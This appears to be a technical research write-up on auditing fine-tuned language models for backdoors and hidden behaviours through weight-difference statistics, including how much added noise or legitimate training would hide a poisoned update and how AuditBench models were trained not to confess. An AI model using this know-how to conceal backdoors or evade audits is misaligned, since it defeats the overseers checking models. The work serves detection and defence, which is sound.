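| Noise | s as a share of the threshold | John's test, σ unknown | Best test, σ unknown | Best test, σ known |
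|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 95% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 2.5% | 64% | 38% | 41% | 99.9% |
| 3% | 53% | 16% | 16% | 95% |
| 5% | 32% | 6% | 6% | 31% |

At 2% noise, no singular value of Y stands out, yet John's test would almost always detect the update. Hiding the update from tests that use the whole spectrum takes at least 3% noise, about twice as much as hiding it from a test of the top singular value. That is still within Llama 3.1 8B's estimated noise budget of 5% to 6%. At 5% noise, an auditor who doesn't know σ has almost no chance of detecting this update from the singular values of a single matrix.

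Spreading the update over more components therefore helps the hider less than the threshold alone implies. If the shift in John's statistic must stay below one standard deviation, the largest update norm that the noise can hide grows with the fourth root of R instead of the square root. For 16 components at 5% noise, this lowers the limit from 0.31% of W's norm to 0.19%.

The rates in the table are limits for very large matrices with a few components, so they are approximate for 16 components in a matrix of this size. The best tests require the auditor to know the number and strength of the components, but John's test doesn't require this information and performs nearly as well.

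More seriously, John's test reacts to anything that makes the singular values more unequal than isotropic noise would. Slightly different noise levels across rows could trigger it, and so could a harmless fine-tune with a few strong components. A positive result is therefore hard to interpret without a null model of how legitimate training distributes its changes among directions.

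## How concentrated real fine-tuning updates are

Whether an update rises above the spectral detection threshold depends on its size and on how much of that size lies in its strongest direction. Rearranging the threshold formula separates the two. Noise hides the strongest direction of D when

$$\frac{\|N\|}{\|D\|} > (mn)^{1/4}\,\frac{s_1}{\|D\|}.$$

The right-hand side depends only on the shape of the matrix and the concentration of the update. In a square matrix with 4,096 rows, the first factor is 64. Hiding a rank-one update therefore takes noise with 64 times the update's norm, while hiding an update spread evenly over 400 directions takes 3.2 times. Multiplying by ‖D‖/‖W‖ gives the noise norm as a fraction of the base weights' norm, which an auditor can compare with the noise budget.

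Researchers measure concentration in different ways. The stable rank, ‖D‖²/s₁², is the most useful one here, because the strongest direction's share of the squared norm is one divided by it. The effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big),$$

where p_i is either a singular value's share of the total or its square's share of the total of squares. These choices matter. An update with one singular value of 10 and fifteen of 1 has a stable rank of 1.15. Its effective rank is 2.1 with squares and 10 without them.

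### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) measured the effective rank of updates to RoBERTa-base, a small language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Full fine-tuning consistently produced updates with an effective rank above 400. Pure noise in a 768-by-768 matrix, the size of this model's attention matrices, has an effective rank of about 620 when computed from the singular values rather than their squares. The spectrum of the full fine-tuning updates was therefore much closer to that of noise than to that of a rank-one update.

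A LoRA update of rank 8 cannot have an effective rank above 8, but setting a high rank does not guarantee a spread-out update. LoRA multiplies the product of its two factors by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a constant the trainer picks. With r = 768, the effective rank exceeded 100 when α was twice the rank, but stayed below 50 when α was 8.

LoRA updates can also be strong enough to change the leading singular directions of the whole weight matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues call a singular direction of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if it has low cosine similarity with every singular direction of the base matrix. In Llama 2 7B, they found intruders among the ten strongest directions after LoRA fine-tuning at ranks up to at least 256, but almost never after full fine-tuning.

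An intruder, meaning a component that reaches the top ten without resembling any of W's own directions, needs a gain at least comparable to W's typical gain. By the threshold formula, isotropic noise would have to be about as large as W itself to hide an intruder, and noise that large would make the model unusable.

However, fine-tuning doesn't need such strong components. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a rank-8 adapter at different learning rates, the models reached similar accuracy, but higher learning rates produced many more intruders.

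### Sparse updates from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers and rewards the good ones, leaves many weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after this kind of training. They counted methods that learn from preferences between answers as reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers.

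Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the measurement with a test suited to the bfloat16 format. They found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. They attribute much of the sparsity to rounding. Neighbouring bfloat16 values differ by 0.4% to 0.8%, so a weight that moves by less than half that step rounds back to its old value. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity.

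These figures also give a rough estimate of the update's size. If a fifth of the weights each move by one step, the norm of D is about 0.25% of the norm of W. The percentage is lower if the weights that move are mostly small.

Sparse updates can still have nearly full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the average update matrix had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. An update like this could still be concentrated in one very strong direction, because rank counts every non-zero singular value, however small. Rounding alone can make a concentrated update full-rank by scattering small errors across the matrix. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Schulman in which rank-one LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning. This suggests that the useful part of such an update can fit into very few directions, though unrestricted training may not put it there.

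Isotropic noise would destroy the sparsity. If a typical weight is 0.02 and the noise has 5% of W's norm, only about 4% of bfloat16 weights would round back to their original values. A publisher who claimed to have used reinforcement learning would then have to explain why almost every weight had changed, though this would look normal after supervised fine-tuning.

The positions of the changes are partly predictable. Zhu and colleagues compared which weights changed in one block across five reinforcement-learning runs from the same base model. For the query matrix, the overlap between two runs (positions changed in both, divided by positions changed in either) averaged 0.58, against 0.43 expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that different reinforcement-learning models do not converge along shared directions, whereas supervised models do. These findings are compatible because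 two runs can change the same weights by different amounts or in opposite directions. An auditor could therefore learn where to expect changes without knowing their size or direction in advance.

### How the training recipe shapes the spectrum

The same adapter architecture can produce a concentrated or a spread-out update depending on the training method and learning rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained rank-16 adapters for eight Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems and tracked the updates' effective rank, calculated from squared singular values. Under GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each problem, the effective rank fell during training at all four learning rates. Under supervised fine-tuning, it fell at the lowest and highest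 rates but rose after about 25 steps at the two middle rates. Those middle rates also gave the best results for models that benefited from the training.

To find the cause, Liu and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time. Training on the model's own correct answers instead of the dataset's still behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Training began to behave like GRPO once they subtracted the average reward for a problem from each answer's reward.

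They explain this with a simplified mathematical model of two opposing effects. Consistent gradients strengthen directions that already respond strongly, in proportion to the learning rate. Random variation in the gradients spreads the update over other directions, in proportion to the square of the learning rate. Subtracting the average reward weakens both effects, but it weakens the spreading more, so the update becomes concentrated.

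An auditor who treats concentration as suspicious would therefore flag some adapters because of how they were trained. Concentration also depends on the optimizer. Liu and colleagues cite work in which the Muon optimizer gave LoRA updates an effective rank close to the maximum the adapter allowed.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

The most direct evidence that a behaviour can sit in one direction comes from SVD rank truncation. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents the method and tests it on AuditBench, a collection of 56 language models with 14 implanted behaviours. Their developers had also trained the models not to confess. For each weight matrix, the auditor decomposes the weight difference, keeps only its strongest component and adds that to the base model:

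$$W + s_1 u_1 v_1^\top.$$

The auditor then questions this truncated model. In the experiments, the model was given 15 prompts asking about any unusual habits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the implanted behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right. The success rate was 85% to 98% for models trained on synthetic documents describing the behaviour, but only 18% to 38% for those trained on chat transcripts demonstrating it.

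The proposed explanation is that the strongest component carries the behaviour and weaker ones carry the training against confession. In one document-trained adapter for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the strongest direction held at least half of their squared norm. The transcript-trained adapters generally had higher stable ranks, and the behaviour may be harder to separate there.

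Another plausible cause of the gap is that transcript-trained models seldom confessed even before they were trained not to. They did so 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for document-trained models, so removing that training perfectly would still leave them seldom describing their own behaviour. A low success rate therefore shows only that the questions failed to bring out the behaviour, not that truncation removed it. A strong component also doesn't have to matter for behaviour. Liu and colleagues cite the study *Spectral Surgery*, which found that some components of trained LoRA updates contribute little to performance or even reduce it.

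These tests did not add noise, but the threshold formula suggests how noise would affect the results. If an update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a stable rank of 2 and the noise has ten times the update's norm, the update's strongest component would be 4.5 times the detection threshold. The recovered directions would have a squared overlap of 95% with the true ones. Truncation would also discard most of the noise, so it could still work well on a document-trained model. A behaviour that needs several weaker components would degrade at lower noise levels, because noise hides those components first.

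### When norms work better than concentration

A strong top direction helps an auditor find an update, but it may not reveal whether the update is malicious. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Lelle's spread of norms separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly, but measures of how far the largest singular values stood out had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.64. Lelle concludes that the backdoor makes the update larger across many matrices without forming a dominant direction within them.

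Lelle's own results support the weaker conclusion that the poisoned adapters' spectra were somewhat more concentrated, even though the top direction did not stand out more. Lower entropy of the singular values means a more concentrated spectrum, and entropy was lower in the poisoned adapters. This measure, which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also use, had an AUC of 0.81 across all matrices and 0.92 for the MLP matrices alone.

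Two differences could explain why concentration worked better for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. They examined a single layer, whereas Lelle averaged over 28, which could dilute a change confined to a few layers. Lelle also added only 15 to 24 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones, so the clean task would largely determine the strongest directions in both groups.

The training recipe may also have contributed. Lelle used supervised fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.0002, within the range where Liu and colleagues saw the spectrum spread out. That spreading could have offset any concentration caused by the backdoor.

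Rank is a less convincing explanation, because Lelle's norm statistics also separated the groups at ranks 8 and 32. Rank did affect the backdoor, however. With 25 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked on 53% of triggered prompts at rank 8 and on all of them at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on the ordinary task hardly changed. The backdoor seems to have worked better with more than a few directions, although changing the rank can also change how effectively an adapter trains.

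### Why noise spoils size statistics first

Norms and histograms do not depend on how a matrix's entries are arranged, so noise about as large as the update's entries is enough to disturb them. A singular value decomposition can find an update beneath much larger noise because it uses the alignment of those entries.

Lelle's statistic shows how little noise that takes. Poisoning raised the spread of norms by about 4%. Suppose someone merged a poisoned adapter into the base model and added isotropic noise with the same σ everywhere. If a is the typical size of an update entry in some matrix, the auditor would measure

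$$\sqrt{a^2 + \sigma^2},$$

which varies less between matrices than a does. Noise only about 30% as large as a typical entry of the update would cancel the 4% rise. With more noise, the spread would fall below that of any clean adapter, and a detector with a fixed threshold would classify the model as clean.

Other size statistics move in the opposite direction. One is weight drift, which Pallakonda and colleagues compared between backdoored agents and their benign twins. The largest values came from an MLP matrix in an early layer, which had drifted 2.20 times as far in the backdoored agent as in its twin at 4 billion parameters and 1.46 times as far at 8 billion.

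Some of that gap came from longer training. The poisoned dataset was twice as large, so the backdoored agents trained for about 400 steps and the twins for 200. At equal step counts, the ratios fell to 1.95 and 1.25. The second ratio is below the 1.3 cut-off that Pallakonda and colleagues suggest, although their separate test on the model's activations still distinguished the larger agent from its twin. They also trained only one twin per size. Random seeds caused more variation than poisoning in Lelle's larger model, which is a reason to train several twins.

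Noise would generally increase this drift, with or without a backdoor, by an amount that depends on how the weights are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, noise with 5% of their norm moves the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic by only about 0.0003, a tenth of the smaller twin's drift. Reaching Pallakonda and colleagues' value of 0.041 would take noise of about 64%. The matrix that produced that value probably has an unusual distribution, perhaps with many weights near zero, and small noise could move its statistic as much as training does. A benign model with noise might then drift further than a backdoored one without it, so the ratio would no longer be evidence of poisoning.

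### Measured updates against the threshold

The next table applies the threshold formula to three kinds of update. A rank-16 update must have at least a sixteenth of its squared norm in its strongest direction, which gives a lower limit for Lelle's adapters even without their spectra. The first row uses a matrix with 4,096 rows as an example. The last row assumes that RoBERTa's update is spread evenly over 400 directions, and a stronger top direction would raise the figure.

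| Update | Matrix | Strongest direction's share of squared norm | Noise needed to hide it, relative to the update's norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document-trained AuditBench adapter | 4,096 × 4,096 | 50% to 100% | 45 to 64 times |
| Lelle's adapters, query matrix | 1,536 × 1,536 | at least 6% | at least 10 times |
| Lelle's adapters, MLP gate matrix | 8,960 × 1,536 | at least 6% | at least 15 times |
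| RoBERTa, full fine-tuning | 768 × 768 | 0.25% | 1.4 times |

Whether a model could tolerate that noise depends on the size of the update. In Lelle's clean adapters, a typical update entry was 0.00016 in the query matrices and 0.00029 in the gate matrices. If a typical base weight is 0.02, the norms of these updates are 0.8% and 1.4% of W's norm. Hiding their strongest directions would take noise of at least 8% and 22%, more than the 5% to 6% that the larger Llama 3.1 8B is estimated to tolerate.

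Full fine-tunes can be much smaller. Khilar's clean fine-tunes changed the scanned weights by about 0.1% of the base norm. In a square matrix with 4,096 rows, noise of about 0.3% would hide an update of that size spread evenly over 400 directions. Even if a quarter of the update's squared norm lay in one direction, hiding that direction would take noise of 3.2%, which is still within the budget.

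Isotropic noise is unlikely to hide a typical LoRA adapter but could hide a small full fine-tune. An adapter's update is easier for the auditor to detect because it is larger as well as low-rank. People usually train adapters with higher learning rates. Shuttleworth and colleagues, for example, used 0.0003 for a rank-4 adapter and 0.00001 for full fine-tuning. These estimates assume isotropic noise and a test that uses only the top singular value of one matrix. Tests that use the whole spectrum or combine many matrices could detect more.

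### A small change inside a large fine-tune

If most of the update is legitimate, an auditor who finds it must still separate out the targeted part. The update is D = L + T, where L is the legitimate part and T is the targeted part. If L is large, its strongest directions come first in the decomposition, and the auditor may see only T's effect on the weaker directions.

Lelle's measurements allow a rough estimate of T's size. The typical entry in the gate matrices grew from 0.000285 in clean adapters to 0.000293 in poisoned ones. If the extra part is perpendicular to the rest, its norm is

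$$\sqrt{2.93^2 - 2.85^2}\,/\,2.85 \approx 24\%$$

of the clean update's. In the query matrices, the same calculation gives about 13%. Assuming again that a typical base weight is 0.02, hiding the extra part in the gate matrices would take noise of about 21% if it lay in one direction, but only 5% if it were spread over 16. In the query matrices, the corresponding levels are 4% and 1%. Noise could therefore bury the backdoor's contribution in some matrices while leaving the adapter itself in plain view.

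Ordinary training can hide T without added noise. Abro and Tahir found that most of one full fine-tune's spectrum resembled pure noise. If nearly all of L resembles noise, then in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix it hides a rank-one T with less than 1/64 of L's norm. A larger T would appear among the outliers, but Abro and Tahir's matrix had 30 outliers, and the auditor would have to decide which to investigate.

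The studies with the clearest signals used a large share of poisoned data. In Pallakonda and colleagues' weight comparison, half of the training conversations were poisoned. Their other experiments suggest that a backdoor doesn't need such a large share. In 161 runs on the 4-billion-parameter model, training never installed a backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but often did with about 1,000 or more. The number of poisoned examples predicted success better than their share of the data did.

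The experiments used at most 3,181 benign examples, so it is uncertain whether this holds for much larger fine-tunes. If it does, a thousand poisoned examples could be enough in a dataset of a million, or 0.1% of the total. The legitimate part of the update would probably grow with the extra training, while the targeted part might stay about the same size.

SVD rank truncation is less useful when an update is spread over more components. Researchers tried it on a model trained to exploit 52 biases in a reward model, a system that scores answers during training. The update's stable ranks were much higher than in AuditBench. With one component per matrix, the investigator identified none of the biases in its ten guesses. With two or three, it identified three biases, but it suspected that reward models were involved only when it had three components. In a large fine-tune, the first few components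 might reflect only the legitimate task. Noise would then hide the weaker components, and the auditor would have an innocent explanation for everything still visible.

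## What an auditor gains by knowing where to look

In a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a component doesn't move the top singular value of Y until s reaches about 64σ, because a singular value decomposition searches every possible direction. An auditor with a good idea of what the update reads or writes can skip most of that search.

### Thresholds with known directions

Let D = s u vᵀ, and suppose the auditor knows the input direction v, perhaps because a particular word has come under suspicion. Multiplying the weight difference by v gives

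$$Yv = s\,u + Nv.$$

Since v has length one, Nv is a vector of m independent random numbers with standard deviation σ. The auditor doesn't know u and can't tell which part of this vector to examine, but can measure its length. Noise alone gives ‖Yv‖² an average of σ²m and a standard deviation of σ²√(2m), and the update raises the average by s². The rise equals z standard deviations when

$$s = \sigma\,(2m)^{1/4}\sqrt z,$$

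which is about 21σ for m = 4,096 and z = 5.

An auditor who also knows the output direction can compute a single number,

$$u^\top Y v = s + u^\top N v,$$

in which the noise has standard deviation σ. An update of 5σ then shifts the result by five standard deviations. If the auditor sets the alarm at three, either test raises a false alarm on fewer than one clean matrix in 600 and misses 2% to 4% of updates at these strengths.

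The last column of the table uses the earlier example of a rank-one update with 0.1% of W's norm.

| What the auditor knows | Test | s needed | Noise that would hide the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither direction | Top singular value of Y | 64σ | 6.4% |
| That v lies within 256 known dimensions | Top singular value of Y restricted to those inputs | 32σ | 13% |
| v | Length of Yv | 21σ | 19% |
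| u and v | uᵀYv | 5σ | 82% |

Llama 3.1 8B's estimated noise budget of 5% to 6% is almost enough to hide this update from a blind search, but far too little to hide it from someone who knows v.

In the second row, the auditor knows less precisely where to look and restricts Y to a smaller set of inputs. The noise remains isotropic after this restriction, so the usual threshold formula applies to a matrix with 4,096 rows and 256 columns. More generally, *Detection problems in the spiked matrix models* (2023) reports that several algorithms work on weaker signals when the hidden direction comes from a low-dimensional family.

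Without information about u, no test of Yv does better than measuring its length. *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this assuming every output direction is equally likely, which makes the likelihood ratio an increasing function of the length alone. It also proves that every test fails when s²/σ² is small compared with √m. In a matrix of this size √m is 64, so these tests cannot detect updates well below 8σ.

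Unlike the test of total energy, the length test doesn't require the auditor to know σ in advance. The auditor can estimate σ from Y, because an update of 21σ adds less than 0.003% to the matrix's total energy.

An auditor is more likely to have a list of candidate directions than a single known one. Under pure noise, the highest-scoring of K candidates scores about √(2 ln K) standard deviations. That is 4.7 for a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 6.6 for all 2.5 billion pairs of an input word and an output word. Searching every pair therefore requires an s of about 7σ, a ninth of the blind threshold.

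The list has to include a direction close to v, though. If the best candidate has a cosine of c with v, s must be at least 21σ/c for the length test to work. If c is below about a third, the auditor would do better to ignore the candidates and decompose Y. Knowing the trigger may not be enough, because the activation it produces can overlap only partly with v. If their cosine is 0.1, s would have to be more than 200σ for the length test to work.

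The test with both directions is closely related to what the layer does when the trigger appears. For an input x, the quantity

$$\frac{u^\top Y x}{\sigma\,\|x\|}$$

has a standard deviation of 1 and an average of s cos(v, x)/σ, which is the output ratio along u. The auditor and the later layers therefore face the same noise. Suppose the behaviour works only if the update writes at least five times the noise's typical amount along u. An auditor who runs this test with the trigger's activation and the right u will then see a shift of at least five standard deviations. Noise can hide such an update only from someone who doesn't know what it reads and writes.

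Later layers might be able to use a weaker signal than that, especially if many matrices contribute to the behaviour. If 64 matrices each contribute one standard deviation, the combined signal is eight standard deviations, but the auditor needs the right directions for all 64 to detect it.

### A watermark beneath the weights

Someone who plants a pattern in a model's weights knows where to look for it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses this to trace stolen models. Its forensic watermark is a faint pattern in one of the model's matrices that encodes in 128 bits when and where that copy of the model existed. The main obstacle to reading it is the model's own weights, which are much larger than the pattern and act as noise.

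The method first converts the 128 bits into a longer code that tolerates some errors, then spreads the code over R randomly chosen weights. Each chosen weight changes by

$$\gamma = \frac{6\,\sigma_W}{\sqrt R},$$

where σ_W is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. With a million chosen weights, that is 0.6% of σ_W, far too little to notice in any one of them. The owner, who knows the positions and signs, can add them up. For a bit that uses all R weights, the pattern contributes Rγ = 6σ_W√R to the sum, while the ordinary weights contribute a random total of about σ_W√R. The bit therefore stands out by six standard deviations. This is the same calculation as for uᵀYv, with an arbitrary known pattern in place of u vᵀ.

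The watermark also survived fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues trained the marked model on 1.2 million tokens at learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits changed, and the decoder recovered the whole message without error. Their error-correcting code can fix only about 7 wrong bits in 511, or 1.4%, so the actual error rate must have been well below 3%. The watermark is robust partly because they chose a pattern perpendicular to the gradient from one batch of ordinary text. However, they marked only one layer, the fine-tune was short, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

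By the same arithmetic, isotropic noise would barely affect the bit. Noise with 5% of the weights' norm would raise the standard deviation of the sum by about 0.1%, so the bit would stand out by 5.99 standard deviations instead of six.

### A score for every token in the vocabulary

An auditor who examines somebody else's fine-tune has no such key, but can draw up a list of candidates. Khilar uses the whole vocabulary. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a word, the matrices that read that word in the early layers should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. (Petrowitsch and colleagues also built a variant of their readout that looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour.)

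The method first estimates how each token k is represented when it enters a given layer. Khilar runs the base model on five neutral sentence openings, each followed by k, and averages the activations that enter the layer to get x(k). The suspect model never runs, which matters to an auditor who doesn't trust it.

Khilar then subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune of the same base model from the suspect's, which gives a difference ΔW for each matrix. The raw score of a token is

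$$q(k) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} \|\Delta W_j\, x(k)\|,$$

where M is either the query, key and value matrices of one layer or the input matrices of its MLP block. This is essentially the length test, with tens of thousands of candidates for v.

Raw scores turned out to be almost useless. Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes and found that their scores correlated at 0.78. Every fine-tune of a given base model tends to amplify the same directions, so some tokens always score high. The remedy is a null model for each token. Khilar takes five clean fine-tunes, computes the score for each of the ten pairs among them, and uses the mean μ(k) and standard deviation τ(k) of those scores to standardise the suspect's:

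$$z(k) = \frac{q(k) - \mu(k)}{\tau(k)}.$$

Each token's score is its highest z across layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The method outputs the top-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. Khilar tried the method both with and without standardisation on three triggers, and it recovered all three with standardisation and none without. The clean fine-tunes did not have to be trained on the suspect's task.

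Khilar tested 12 backdoored models, eight of which were trained with some or all of the weights in their first six layers frozen. Using each layer's own activations, Khilar recovered the right word in all 12 models, compared with 8 when using the token's initial vector at every layer.

The main tests used two small models, SmolLM2 and GPT-2-medium, each with about 360 million parameters. Khilar trained them to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the backdoored versions, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with the user's wrong answer. The training data also paired correct answers with decoy phrases that shared a word with the trigger, so a detector could not succeed just by registering that some opening phrase was special.

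In all 14 models with an ordinary backdoor, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" ranked first among 49,152. Khilar had fixed the scoring method before designing these triggers, although experiments with some of them influenced the choice of layers. The 14 models used only six different phrases, so they amount to fewer than 14 independent cases. The method also succeeded on six half-billion-parameter Qwen models, but Khilar counts these separately because they had learned the task poorly.

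An auditor can use the same score for the simpler task of detecting whether a backdoor exists. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among clean models kept out of the calibration, and every backdoored model scored above it. The margins ranged from 1.34 to 12.3 times the threshold. They were smallest for Qwen, where the threshold came from a single clean model.

These results come from one synthetic task, where 12.5% of the training examples carried the trigger. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, raw scores ranked a trigger word between 370th and 666th. Khilar did not run the standardised version at that size. Khilar also shows that adversaries who know the statistic can defeat it.

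A high score doesn't show that the scanned weights produce the behaviour. When Khilar restored all of those weights to their base values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. In another model, the trigger ranked first even though the backdoor had stopped working. The score is therefore better evidence of what a model learned to detect in training than of how it behaves now.

Isotropic noise in the scanned layers would add about σ²m‖x(k)‖² to the squared length for every token. This would raise every score, so clean fine-tunes without noise would be the wrong comparison. An auditor could estimate σ from the weight difference and add matching noise to the clean models before standardising. As in any length test, the trigger word would still stand out only if it overlapped strongly with v.

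### Evidence in a few of many places

A model with 32 layers and seven matrices per layer has 224 matrices, and a targeted update may change only some of them. Suppose the auditor has one test result for each matrix, scaled so that clean matrices give independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best way to combine these results depends on how many matrices the update changed.

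Checking only the largest result works well when one or two matrices changed strongly, since the largest of 224 clean results is seldom much above 3.3. Summing all the results works better when many matrices changed weakly. If k results each shift by μ, the sum shifts by kμ/√224 standard deviations.

Higher criticism is a method for the cases in between. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, take the name from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. Donoho and Jin do this at every significance level α up to some limit and keep the largest value:

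$$\mathrm{HC} = \max_{0<\alpha\le\alpha_0} \frac{\sqrt n\,\big(F(\alpha) - \alpha\big)}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}.$$

Here n is the number of tests and F(α) is the fraction of them that are significant at level α. If 25 of the 224 matrices were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 11 expected by chance, this quantity would be 4.2 even if no single matrix stood out.

Donoho and Jin prove that when the number of tests, n, is large, higher criticism succeeds whenever the best possible test would, without requiring knowledge of how many results shifted or by how much, as the best test does. Looking only at the largest result works equally well when fewer than about n^(1/4) results have shifted, but less well when between n^(1/4) and √n have. For 224 matrices, those limits are about 4 and 15.

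They also found that weak shifts are often easiest to recognise far out in the tail, at around twice the size of the shift. A matrix with a shift of 1 is about seven times as likely as a clean one to give a result above 2, but only about three times as likely to give one above 1.

Layers also have an order, and an update might occupy several neighbouring ones. A scan statistic takes advantage of this by computing

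$$T_I = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|I|}} \sum_{i \in I} z_i$$

for every run I of consecutive layers and keeping the largest value. If 8 neighbouring layers out of 32 each shift by 1.5, the correct run gives 4.2, while the sum over the whole model gives only 2.1.

Searching all the runs reduces sensitivity surprisingly little. *Calibrating the scan statistic* (Walther and Perry, 2020) explains that although the number of runs among n positions grows with the square of n, they overlap so much that their maximum behaves like the maximum of about n independent tests. Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the critical value, which a result must exceed to count as a detection, only from 4.14 to 5.21.

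Long runs offer fewer independent chances for a false alarm, so a popular correction lowers their critical value. With 1,000 positions, it also raises the critical value for a single changed position from 4.14 to 5.09, making that change harder to detect. For very large n, the correction provably detects runs of every length as well as any test can. But Walther and Perry show that theorems of this kind can still hold for a test whose critical value is higher by 100, so they don't rule out the loss at 1,000 positions. An auditor with a few hundred matrices should therefore set thresholds with simulations or clean fine-tunes.

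### Changes confined to part of a matrix

An update can also be confined to some of the rows and columns of one matrix, for example because it affects only a few of a layer's units. *Detection of a sparse submatrix of a high-dimensional noisy matrix* (Butucea and Ingster, 2011) studies a block whose entries are all at least a, surrounded by pure noise. It combines a test that adds up the whole matrix with one that tries every possible block of the right size. The next table uses these results to give the approximate value of a that each test needs in a square matrix with 4,096 rows, and adds the spectral detection threshold for comparison. For the first test, this is the value that shifts the total by five standard deviations.

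| Rows and columns in the block | Total of all entries | Top singular value | Every possible block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80σ | 4σ | 1.2σ |
| 64 | 5σ | 1σ | 0.5σ |
| 512 | 0.08σ | 0.13σ | 0.13σ |

Checking every possible block is the most sensitive way to detect a small one, but a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains more than 10^280 blocks with 64 rows and 64 columns. Ma and Wu (2013) prove in *Computational barriers in minimax submatrix detection* that if the planted clique problem is as hard as researchers believe, no fast test can match this sensitivity for blocks with fewer than roughly p^(2/3) rows in a matrix with p rows. For p = 4,096, that limit is 256 rows. For larger blocks, adding up all the entries in the matrix is about as good as any test.

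The total is less useful for real updates than these numbers imply, because positive and negative changes cancel. The singular value decomposition doesn't have this problem as long as the signs line up along one direction.

A fast search can do well in practice despite the lack of a guarantee. Butucea and Ingster used a procedure that starts from random rows, picks the columns with the largest sums over those rows, then picks the best rows for those columns, and repeats until the total stops growing. With 10,000 random starts, it came very close to the theoretical limit in matrices with 200 and 500 rows. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows would require a much larger search.

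### Pooling layers that share a direction

An auditor can also combine weak evidence from several layers in a single decomposition. The blocks of a language model all add their outputs to the same residual stream, so an output direction u has the same coordinates in every layer. If L matrices all write along u, the auditor can place them side by side and decompose the resulting wide matrix.

Baharav, Nicol and colleagues (2025), in *Stacked SVD or SVD stacked?*, work out what this achieves for large data sets, such as gene measurements from several patients. When the matrices have equal sizes and equally strong components, the threshold falls by a factor of L^(1/4). The earlier threshold formula shows why. The joined component has a singular value of s√L, and the threshold for a matrix with n rows and Ln columns is σ√n L^(1/4). Each layer's component therefore needs only

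$$s > \frac{\sigma\sqrt n}{L^{1/4}}.$$

For 32 square matrices with 4,096 rows, that is 27σ instead of 64σ.

Decomposing each matrix separately and averaging the recovered directions does not lower the threshold. If every layer has a component of 40σ, the separate decompositions recover nothing, but decomposing the joined matrix recovers u with a squared overlap of 0.74.

This gain assumes that most of the layers contain the update, because the others contribute only noise. By Baharav and colleagues' formula for unequal strengths, joining all 32 matrices is better than treating them separately only if at least six carry the component. If only four do, joining all 32 raises the threshold to 76σ, which is worse than not joining them at all. An auditor who knew which four to join would have a threshold of only 45σ. Knowing which layers contain the update therefore helps even an auditor who knows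 nothing about its directions. An auditor who doesn't know the layers can get part of the benefit by joining every run of consecutive layers in turn, as in a scan statistic, which takes 528 decompositions for 32 layers.

Pooling helps much more when the auditor also knows the input direction of each layer's component. The auditor can then average the vectors Yv from all L layers, which reduces the noise by a factor of √L. *Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics* (2020) gives the corresponding limit for detecting an average shift in n samples of d numbers each, about d^(1/4)/√n. Over 32 layers, the detection threshold of the length test falls from 21σ to 3.8σ. If the auditor knows the output direction too, the threshold falls from 5σ to 0.9σ, so pooling can reveal an update that is weaker than the noise along its own direction in every layer.

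These are best cases, because they assume the same output direction, sign and strength in every layer. Baharav and colleagues find that decomposing matrices separately generally works better than joining them when their directions differ strongly. Higher criticism and scan statistics also assume independence, which can fail. Khilar tried several scores that reward tokens for ranking high in many layers, and they did worse than the plain maximum. Words spelled like the trigger scored high in the same layers as the trigger, so agreement between layers didn't separate them.

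### Noise in layers that the update does not use

Khilar added noise as large as an ordinary fine-tune to layers that the training had not changed, and the backdoors stayed intact. Detection then depended on whether the scan included the layers that carried the signal.

This noise misdirects the search but doesn't cover the update, so an auditor who examined the layers carrying the backdoor would have seen the update at full strength. The threshold formulas therefore don't apply to these results. Checking the singular values of the weight change might also have exposed the noisy layers, because isotropic noise produces none beyond the edge of the noise spectrum, whereas the fine-tuning update that Abro and Tahir examined had 30.

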